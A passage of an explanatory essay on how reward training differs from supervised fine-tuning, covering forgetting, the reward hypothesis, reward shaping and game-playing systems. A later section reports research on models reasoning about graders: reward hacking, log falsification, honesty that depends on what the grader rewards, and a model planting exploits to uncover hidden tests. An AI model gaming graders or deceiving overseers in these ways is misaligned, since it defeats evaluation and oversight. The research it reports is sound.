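Barto and Dietterich conclude from this example that supervised learning cannot solve such tasks even with a perfect teacher. That is true when the recordings are fixed. But an instructor could sit beside the learner and name the right steering action at every position the learner gets into, including those at the edge of the road, and this feedback would still consist of answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues that learning from on-policy data can improve performance even if the same expert provides the supervision. The car's problem therefore comes from the fixed data, and solving it does not require replacing the answers with scores.

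Other tasks do need scores. In Christiano's example, an expert builds a block tower quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. The learner is clumsier, and its tower falls whenever it stacks the blocks quickly. It should stack them slowly, but the expert never does, so no number of demonstrations will include slow stacking. A learner trained to imitate the expert will probably build fast and fail, which at least resembles what the expert does 1% of the time.

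A score would solve this problem if the learner sometimes tried going slowly, because its slow towers would stay up and earn a reward, while its fast ones would fall. An instructor who watched the learner and told it what the expert would do next would not help, because the expert would place the next block quickly. The expert could build slowly on purpose, but finding a method the learner can manage may be harder than building the tower, since it requires knowing exactly what the learner can do. If the expert's towers are always both tall and stable, the demonstrations also don't show which of the two the learner should give up when it can't manage both.

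### What makes a model lose old abilities

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at things it could do before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In several experiments, supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, and researchers have tried to establish which difference between the two methods is responsible.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, some with rewards and others on demonstrations, so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. As the models trained with rewards got better at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests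 hardly changed, while the models trained on demonstrations lost a good deal of their earlier ability, especially in mathematics.

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem from the MNIST digits. They first trained a network to sort pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit. The supervised version used labels that followed one arbitrary choice among the correct answers, while the reward version let the network settle on any of them.

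A curve fitted to the KL divergence between the old and new policies, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. The size of the change in the network's parameters explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how it was measured. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

A simplified case shows why reward training moves the policy less than supervised training. Suppose an image shows a 4 and any even digit counts as correct. The network gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "2" a probability of 0.1, and the odd digits 0.4 in total. The smallest change that makes it always correct, measured by the KL divergence of the new policy from the old, is to remove the odd digits and scale up the rest. "4" then gets 0.83 and "2" gets 0.17, for a KL divergence of about 0.51. If the network is instead trained on labels that call every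 even digit "2", it has to move all its probability to "2", for a KL divergence of about 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a policy gradient with pass/fail rewards converges to the successful policy closest to the starting point. The proof uses the opposite direction of KL divergence from the measurements, so the theory does not fully account for the law they found. This matters little in the digit task, because the direction used in the proof also explained 93% of the variation.

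In its most informative test, "RL's Razor" fine-tuned a network on labels calculated to make it always right with the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model. The network forgot less than it did with reward training. Training on labels can therefore preserve old abilities as well as training on rewards, if the labels are close to what the model already does.

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, reward training can also push down the probability of failed attempts. Lai and colleagues (2025) had credited the lower forgetting to this learning from mistakes. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science questions. Two used on-policy data and two used fixed data, and in each pair only one method learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods forgot little and both fixed-data methods forgot much more, while learning from wrong answers made little difference.

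Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about on-policy data with different models and tasks. The demonstrations came from a much larger language model, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In each cell, the first number is the gain on the training task in percentage points, and the second is the average loss on other tasks:

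| Training task | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. Models trained with REINFORCE, which in this experiment did not compare answers within a group, learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot almost as little. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. That leaves the on-policy data as the main explanation for the low forgetting. Fine-tuning with a smaller step size also reduced forgetting, but the models learned the new task less well.

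Fully on-policy training takes a lot of compute because the model has to write new answers at every step. Chen and colleagues tried versions that need less. Fine-tuning a model on correct answers it had written before training began still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with little or no forgetting.

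Chen and colleagues are more doubtful about the KL law. In their experiments, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, and models with lower KL divergence sometimes forgot more. For example, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that trained on its own earlier answers to general-knowledge questions had a lower KL divergence than one that trained on the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4), but lost more on other tasks (34.6 points against 28.9). They also simulated learning with simple bell curves and found that the equivalent of reward training also forgets if the new task is far enough from anything the policy already does. On-policy data reduces forgetting in these studies, but KL divergence probably doesn't fully explain why.

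Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) connect the two objectives most directly in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*. They wanted to shorten the long chains of reasoning that some language models write before answering. They started from GRPO and removed the KL penalty, the baseline and the rescaling of rewards within each group. The reward was 1 for a correct answer of no more than 3,500 tokens and 0 otherwise. With those changes, failed attempts contribute nothing to the gradient and each success contributes the same gradient as a demonstration would, so reinforcement learning becomes supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers.

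The simplified method cut the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, and accuracy rose slightly, from 59.0% to 59.9%. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues changed only the data. Instead of generating new answers at every training step, the model generated enough for 50 steps, trained on them, and repeated this seven times. Its answers got only a little shorter, and its accuracy fell substantially.

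The loss function was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. But the task was easy for this approach, because the models could already solve the problems and only had to favour their shorter solutions. A model that rarely succeeds might still need the parts of GRPO that Zhao and colleagues removed. The result also shows that no general rule determines how fresh the data must be. Generating new answers at the start of each pass prevented most forgetting in Chen and colleagues' work, but a similar schedule was not enough here.

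### Memorising and generalising

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) also compares how well the two kinds of training prepare a model for problems that differ from the training examples. In one test, the model has to combine four cards with arithmetic to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, so a model that has memorized the old values will fail. Chu and colleagues found that reward training helped models handle changes of this kind, while supervised fine-tuning led them to memorize the training examples. The models still needed some supervised fine-tuning before reward training so that they would answer in a consistent format.

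Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, repeated the card game and tested the models at intervals during fine-tuning. The success rates with the changed card values were as follows:

| Model | Best point during fine-tuning | End of fine-tuning | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

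Supervised fine-tuning first improved performance on the changed rule and then damaged it, while performance on the original rule kept improving. Reward training repaired most of the damage, but neither model exceeded its best performance during fine-tuning. When fine-tuning had gone on too long, reward training could not repair the damage.

These results do not contradict the finding that reward training improves generalisation in a heavily fine-tuned model, but they suggest that part of the advantage comes from comparing it with fine-tuning that went on too long. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a rough preprint about one game with success rates below 20%, and the difference for Qwen is only two or three points. Jin and colleagues also chose the best point using scores on the changed rule, which a developer who does not know how the rules will change would not have, so fine-tuning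 looks slightly better than it would in practice.

### Whether rewards add abilities or select among them

Jin and colleagues conclude that reward training restores abilities and does not create new ones. This is one side of a wider dispute in 2025 and 2026. Some researchers think reward training mostly makes a language model use the best of the methods it already has, while others think it can teach the model new abilities.

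Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (*Select and Improve*, 2026) tested this by controlling which methods a model knew. They invented an arithmetic of eleven numbers with shuffled names, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could not simply rely on the arithmetic it had already learned. In some problems, the model was given a starting number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In others, it was given the operations and the result and had to find the starting number. The model could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first type, or backwards from the end, which suits the second.

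One version of the model was fine-tuned on demonstrations of forward reasoning only, another on backward reasoning only, and a third on a random mixture. All three then solved about 80% of problems with two to five operations. The researchers next trained them with rewards on problems with six to nine operations. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. Neither improved on the type of problem that did not suit its method. The mixed model reached at least 95% on both types, mainly because it learned which method to use for each problem.

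This is good evidence for selection, because the three models had similar scores before reward training and differed in the methods in their demonstrations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw a model develop a method that was missing from its demonstrations. Selection can also look like the growth of a new habit. When 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, about 90% of the model's solutions used it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that selection may be why some models trained with rewards start to go back and correct themselves more often.

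The same experiments partly support the other side. The models also made fewer mistakes when they used the right method, and backward reasoning improved considerably on the longer problems. This happened only when the problems in reward training were harder than those in the demonstrations. Krishnamurthy and colleagues connect this with studies in which reward training taught models to combine known steps into longer solutions than any they had seen. They count such combinations as improvements to an existing method, but it is also reasonable to call the result a new ability. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a twenty-step problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve about 36% of such problems, though none of the steps is new.

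The proof in *RL's Razor* has the same difficulty. It describes reward training as keeping the model's successful replies and discarding the rest, but a language model gives every possible reply some probability, however small, so in that sense every correct reply is already available to select. The claim that rewards only select can be tested only if the original model's attempts are limited. Before training, the model in the example would almost certainly fail the twenty-step problem with a thousand attempts and almost certainly solve it with ten million. Its later success would therefore count as a new ability under the first limit and as selection under the second.

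## What a reward can express, and whether the trained system adopts it as a goal

Reward training makes a system better at whatever its reward function rewards, so people can use it to get what they want only if they can express what they want as a reward. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook behind Christiano's definition of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that they always can. His reward hypothesis holds that having any goal or purpose amounts to trying to collect as much total reward as possible, on average, where each reward is a scalar, meaning a single number. On this view, for any goal there is a reward function that gives the highest expected return to the policies that serve the goal best.

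### Five conditions for the reward hypothesis

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a preference between histories, where a history lists everything the system observes and does, in order. Because chance affects what happens, the preference also has to rank lotteries, which assign probabilities to several histories. The paper proves that rewards for single steps can reproduce a preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions.

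Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, either one is preferred or the two are equally good. A magistrate who cannot compare a just sentence with a merciful one violates this condition, because being unable to compare them is different from finding them equally good. If two taxi routes are equally good, a free coffee on one of them settles the choice, but making the merciful sentence slightly more merciful would not settle the magistrate's choice. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out goals that involve such incomparable options.

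Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Suppose a diner prefers pineapple pizza to onion, mushroom to pineapple, and onion to mushroom. No three numbers can reproduce that ranking. But whether a preference is circular can depend on how we describe the outcomes. The blog post *Reward Function Design* discusses a diner who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, which looks self-defeating unless we know that the diner enjoys making the waiter run.

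Independence means that if A is better than B, it stays better when a third option has the same chance of replacing either one. Limits on averages break this condition. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest possible service with an average energy use of at most 10 units per trip. Plan A scores 5 for speed and uses 10 units. Plan B scores 8 but uses 12, which is over the limit, so the company prefers A. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether the taxi follows the chosen plan or plan C, which scores 4 and uses 6 units. The averages are then 4.5 for speed and 8 units of energy with A, and 6 and 9 with B. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B.

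Continuity requires that for any best, middle and worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A passenger who would like to arrive five minutes early, but would not accept any risk of a fatal crash to do so, violates this condition. A reward function cannot reproduce this absolute priority. If arriving early earns 1, arriving on time earns 0 and a crash earns minus a million, the system will accept a crash risk of just under one in a million to arrive early.

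These four conditions are the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Any preference that meets them can be represented by a utility, which assigns a number to each complete history so that expected utility ranks all the lotteries correctly. Designers can then use the change in utility after each step as the reward. However, that change may depend on everything that has happened so far, so computing it may require a memory of the whole history up to that step.

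The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for that memory. An earlier step t may reduce how strongly the system prefers one continuation to another, but it may not reverse the preference:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here u is the utility, and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Someone who usually prefers curry to pasta for dinner, but prefers pasta after a curry lunch, breaks this condition because γ would have to be negative after the curry lunch. When the condition holds, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, which is the ordinary discounted return.

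Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people's choices break the classical axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people express a goal is separate from how they pursue it. This answers the objection if people break the axioms by mistake, but the magistrate may still be unable to rank justice and mercy after careful thought.

### Tasks that depend on the past

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had asked a narrower question about rewards that depend only on the present state and action, which researchers call Markov rewards. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through a reward. Alice can specify the task in three ways:

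- She can list the acceptable policies.
- She can rank policies, for example as great, good or bad, and leave some of them unranked.
- She can rank whole sequences of states and actions, for instance by preferring a safe arrival within 30 steps to reaching a halfway point within 20.

Abel and colleagues prove that for each of the three ways of defining a task, there are tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but it can be any direction. The state is the robot's square, and the four acceptable policies are always up, always down, always left and always right.

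To see why this fails, suppose a run can start on any square. If going up forever and going right forever both earn the highest possible return, up and right must both be best moves on every square. A robot that zigzags between them makes only best moves, so it also earns the highest return. The reward cannot penalise the zigzag, because the reward for going right is the same whether the robot's previous move was right or up. Bowling and colleagues trace a simpler version of this failure to their fifth condition, because which of two moves is better depends on an earlier move.

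Such tasks are common, at least in small artificial environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a reward for a given task and environment or reports that none exists. Alice needs to know the environment, though, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

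Adding memory to the state solves the robot's problem. If the state includes the last direction as well as the square, the reward can be 1 for repeating that direction and 0 for changing it. On a grid of 100 squares, this raises the number of states from 100 to about 400. A task that depends on the exact sequence of the last 20 moves would need more than a trillion states for each square, and a learner that treats each state separately would never see most of them. Alice also has to know in advance which parts of the past matter.

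For language models, this memory often doesn't need to be added, because the score for a whole reply can depend on any feature of the text, such as whether the last paragraph contradicts the first. The limitation matters more when work runs over many sessions, because the model and its grader may no longer have access to the earlier ones.

### Several goals and one number

Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising reward could account for intelligence. They stated that one reward number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk. Vamplew and colleagues dispute this claim in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021).

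Suppose a taxi company serves two districts and wants whichever district gets less service to get as much as possible. One plan gives the districts 10 and 0 units of service, another gives them 0 and 10, and a third gives each of them 4. The company prefers the third plan, but no weighted sum of the two districts' service ranks it highest. If the weights add up to 1, at least one of the first two plans always scores 5 or more, while the third scores 4.

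A different formula can solve this problem. If the reward at the end of the day is the smaller of the two totals, the even plan earns 4 and the others earn 0. One number is enough here, provided whoever computes it has kept the day's totals. The same approach works for many kinds of caution about risk. If the final reward is the square root of the day's profit, a certain profit of 50 earns about 7.1, which is more than the average of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 100.

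The reply fails when the goal concerns averages over many days. Tossing a coin each morning to choose between the two lopsided plans gives each district 5 units on average, which is better than 4. But the expected reward of the toss is the average of the two plans' rewards, so at least one plan must have a reward at least as high. No reward for single days can therefore make the toss the only best choice. The company would have to lengthen the episode to cover many days and score the totals at the end.

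Bowling and colleagues give a similar example about risk. A system receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses an action worth 0 or 1. Its designers score each policy by its average total minus a penalty for variance. Always choosing 1 produces a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result always produces a total of 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the second policy scores higher, but it requires the system to remember the first result. The designers can write a reward for this policy if they add that result to the state.

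Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, prove that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks with several objectives or with attitudes to risk. They also consider modal tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does, such as "never enter a room you could not leave". A reward for what a robot actually does cannot express this task unless the designers have already worked out which rooms have a way out. Although Skalse and Abate called an earlier paper *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, their results are compatible with those of Bowling and colleagues, who would say that each of these tasks breaks at least one of their conditions or assumptions.

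Using several reward numbers would avoid some of these limits. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including the robot's four. However, a learner with separate scores for speed, safety and energy still needs its designers to supply a rule for choosing between a fast plan and a safe one.

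In practice, designers probably have more trouble choosing the numbers than with the limits of what a single number can express. Abel and colleagues repeat Littman and co-authors' observation that it is hard to say how many dollars a scuffed wall or a dropped clean fork should cost a household robot.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers also add rewards that are not part of the goal, because a reward that comes only at the end gives the learner little to go on. The danger is that the learner will pursue these bonuses instead of the goal. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified the bonuses that avoid this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns the bonus

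γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. They proved that bonuses of this form, which they called potential-based, never change which policies are best. They also proved that any bonus of a different form will change the best policy for some combination of environment and original reward.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. The bonuses for a path from s₀ to s₃ are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂). When they are added, the middle terms cancel, leaving Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), which is the same for every path between those two states.

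Suppose a delivery robot can circle through rooms A, B and C, and can leave C through an exit to make a delivery worth 10. A designer might naively add 1 for every move towards the exit. Alternatively, the designer could set the potentials of A, B and C to 0, 1 and 2. Without discounting, one lap then earns:

| Move | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +1 | +1 |
| B to C | +1 | +1 |
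| C back to A | 0 | −2 |
| Whole lap | +2 | 0 |

With the naive bonus, each extra lap earns another 2, so a robot with no time limit does best by never making the delivery. An agent in a well-known boat-racing game did much the same. With potential-based bonuses, circling earns nothing, even with discounting. At a discount factor of 0.9, the bonuses for a lap become 0.9, 0.8 and −2, and their discounted sum is 0.9 + 0.72 − 1.62 = 0.

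### Specifying a goal and adopting it

The results so far show which policies are best under a given reward, but not what a trained system will pursue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner (2022) for the point that a model can reliably earn high rewards without representing reward internally. Turner's argument, which is mainly about policy-gradient methods, can be illustrated by a robot that earns a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin.

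The argument's first premise is that the reward in a policy-gradient update is only a multiplier that sets how strongly training reinforces what the robot has just done. The second is that this reinforcement strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising a crisp packet and moving the arm towards it. The robot would therefore come to seek reward itself only if thoughts about reward were already influencing its actions, and it has no such thoughts at the start of training.

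Training selects for robots that earn a lot of reward, but it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward in training, including a desire to see rubbish in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet most people do not make that their main aim.

The last premise concerns a more capable robot that wants rubbish in the bin and discovers a button that produces reward. If the robot understands that pressing the button would train it to want button presses instead, it has a reason not to press it. The conclusion is that a system trained on reward does not automatically adopt reward as its goal, and that designers should treat reward as a tool for shaping behaviour rather than a statement of what is good.

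An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022) supports the selection part of this argument. They trained an agent on the video game CoinRun and rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, so it had adopted neither the reward nor the coin as its goal. The reward function was correct, but in training, running to the right earned the same reward as going for the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

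Proofs that some learning algorithms converge to the policy with the highest return assume that the system keeps trying every action in every situation. A robot that did so would press the button and learn what it does. Practical systems explore far less, so the proofs don't contradict Turner's conclusion.

Another objection is that some systems plan. A chess program that searches for moves leading to a win chooses them for their expected reward, so seeking reward is part of its design. *Reward Function Design* weakens this objection by noting that a planning system usually compares plans using its learned value function, and that the reward function has no influence until the system has acted. The post gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug. Taking it would be rewarding, but they judge that plan by their learned values and do not want to become addicted. Some people with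 an addiction even take medicines that make the drug less rewarding.

Language models pose a more serious problem for the argument. They learn about rewards, graders and AI training from text before their own reward training begins, so thoughts about reward can influence their answers from the start, and training can then strengthen those thoughts. Højmark and colleagues add that guessing what the grader will reward is useful in almost every training task. It might help with mathematics, programming and writing, whereas knowing how to pick up rubbish helps with only one task.

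### Models that reason about their graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a period of reward training before any safety training. The paper uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how somebody might reward, grade or monitor the task. Metagaming became more common as training went on, both in tests of ability and in tests of whether the model would misbehave. In one test, it increased even though total reasoning stayed about the same. In the tests of misbehaviour, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

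Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% of samples to 58.3% in the released model. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

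A model's statements about graders may have little to do with its behaviour. The blog post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* is sceptical of the published transcripts. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, therefore tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader would change its behaviour.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the automated grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. A model whose only goal is to satisfy users should write in the style that users prefer in its set, while a model whose only goal is to satisfy the grader should write in the grader's preferred style. The researchers included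 both preferences because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too. They used documents instead of instructions in the prompt because models sometimes recognised such instructions as a test.

To check the method, the researchers trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In most comparisons, the method correctly identified whom the version had been trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think the training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

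They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from the same period of training. Later versions more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Choices between users and leadership changed much less, so the models were probably not just becoming more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

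One test involved honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
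| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both conditions. Its rate of 87% was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the larger change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. This is strong evidence that the model's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. However, the evidence comes from a version that had no safety training and that OpenAI never released.

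Reward hacking, or scoring highly in a way the designers did not want, does not prove that a model seeks reward. The model may have learned a narrow trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering who will grade the work. But reward hacking and reward seeking do seem to be connected. On one coding-style choice, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to hack rewards shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points.

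A study of production training at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) suggests that reward hacking can affect behaviour beyond the tasks where it occurs. As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, models trained on open reward hacking misbehaved more on prompts unlike those used in training. Telling a model during training that the hack was acceptable reduced the problem but did not remove it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on o3 and found no such misbehaviour. They had seen very little successful reward hacking in the relevant part of o3's training, so their result is compatible with Anthropic's. They suggest that a model can reason a great deal about graders without developing the broader problems Anthropic found.

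A model can also reason about graders without writing that reasoning down. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of this in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was helping it score well. Sometimes a model's actions are plainly aimed at the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's hidden tests.

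These findings undermine the premise that thoughts about reward have little influence at the start of training, at least for language models. The claim that reward does not automatically become a system's goal still stands, because a model may care about its grader for other reasons. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification or gain influence later. Either kind of model would behave well while being graded. If the grading stopped, a model that wanted approval for its own sake might keep looking for a grader, while one that wanted it as a means to something else would have no further reason to please anyone.

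Researchers have tried to separate these motives by testing whether models are honest about them. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a blog post about a similar model, describes why this is difficult. Almost any question that touched on reward led the model to reason at length about what the questioner wanted it to think, so the results could be interpreted in nearly any way.

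## What success at games shows about rewards

Reward training achieved its best-known results in games, long before anyone used it on chatbots. The reward comes from the game's rules or an on-screen counter, so nobody has to judge how well the system played. Several programs that were rewarded only at the end of each game have become stronger than any human. Their success shows that people can reward a result without knowing how to achieve it, but games also offer conditions that most other tasks lack.

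### The rewards that game-playing systems received

| System | Game | Reward | Human play used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (1992) | Backgammon | Result of the game | None |
| DeepMind's Atari agent (2015) | 49 video games | Change in score, reduced to +1, 0 or −1 | None |
| AlphaGo (2015) | Go | Win or loss | Expert moves, before reward training |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | Win or loss | None |
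| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi and Go | Win, draw or loss | None |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Result, plus bonuses for following human strategies | Recorded games, before and during reward training |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | Weighted sum of many events | None |

TD-Gammon learned to estimate its chance of winning from each position by playing against itself. Tesauro's *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports that a version that began with random play and a plain description of the board reached a strong intermediate level. It came close to the best human players only after Tesauro added hand-crafted features to the description. The dice probably helped too, because they lead to varied positions even when a program always plays the move it rates highest.

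The Atari agent learned each game from scratch, using the same algorithm and settings every time. It reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. Its designers replaced every gain in score with +1 and every loss with −1 so that one step size would suit all the games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent therefore earned the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a dot, although the game gives 200 points for the first ghost and 10 for a dot.

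Earlier chess programs were strong, but *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) points out that adapting them to other games required a great deal of work. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with one algorithm, and its only reward was the result of each game.

Reward training needed more help in longer video games. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players of StarCraft II, a war game with thousands of decisions per match, and imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Reward training raised that to 99.8%. During reward training, AlphaStar also received bonuses for following human opening strategies and a KL penalty for moving away from the imitation policy.

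OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Its designers, who knew the game well, set rewards for many events, including 5 for a win, −1 for a hero's death and 0.006 for each unit of gold. Early in a game, a hero who collected 1,000 gold earned 6, more than the reward for winning. The designers also subtracted the other team's average reward, so that gold counted only as an advantage over the opponents. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in 2019. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported that a one-on-one version rewarded only for winning also learned to play well, but it learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while.

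### AlphaGo Zero and the network trained on human moves

The AlphaGo Zero experiments compare demonstrations and rewards more directly than any of these results. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. The original AlphaGo learned to predict expert moves with a supervised loss and then improved by training on rewards. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

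*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a network with two outputs. One gives a probability p for each possible move, and the other, v, estimates who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This search favours moves with a high p and moves that have led to promising positions. Early in a game, the share of simulations that each move receives becomes its search probability, π. For example, a move with a p of 0.2 that receives 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations has a π of 0.75.

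When the game is over, training lowers the following loss for the positions that occurred in it, apart from a small penalty against overfitting:

loss = (z − v)² − sum over moves of π(move) × log p(move)

Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The first term is a squared error and the second is a cross-entropy, so AlphaGo Zero trains on rewards using two supervised losses. The program produces its own targets, taking the target for v from the result of the game and the target for p from the search. For the move in the example, training would push the network's 0.2 towards 0.75. The search also eases the credit assignment problem by providing a separate target for every move.

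For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network on games between human amateurs from an online Go server. Its loss had the same form, with the human's move in place of the search probabilities. They then tested the networks on games between professionals:

| | Trained on human games | Self-play, 3 days | Larger network, self-play, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
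| Squared error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training. Both used search when they played, so the difference came from training. The self-play networks were also better at predicting who would win the professional games. One sentence in the manuscript states the opposite, but it conflicts with the manuscript's table.

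After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero network later beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm but started with human games and hand-crafted features, and that human knowledge gave it no lasting advantage.

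The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. The human games came from amateurs, while the self-play network learned from 4.9 million games in which search had improved every move. Using search during play also raised the larger network's rating from 3,055 to 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning. The experiment therefore shows that a reward, search and an exact simulator together can do better than imitation.

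### Rewarding a result without knowing the method

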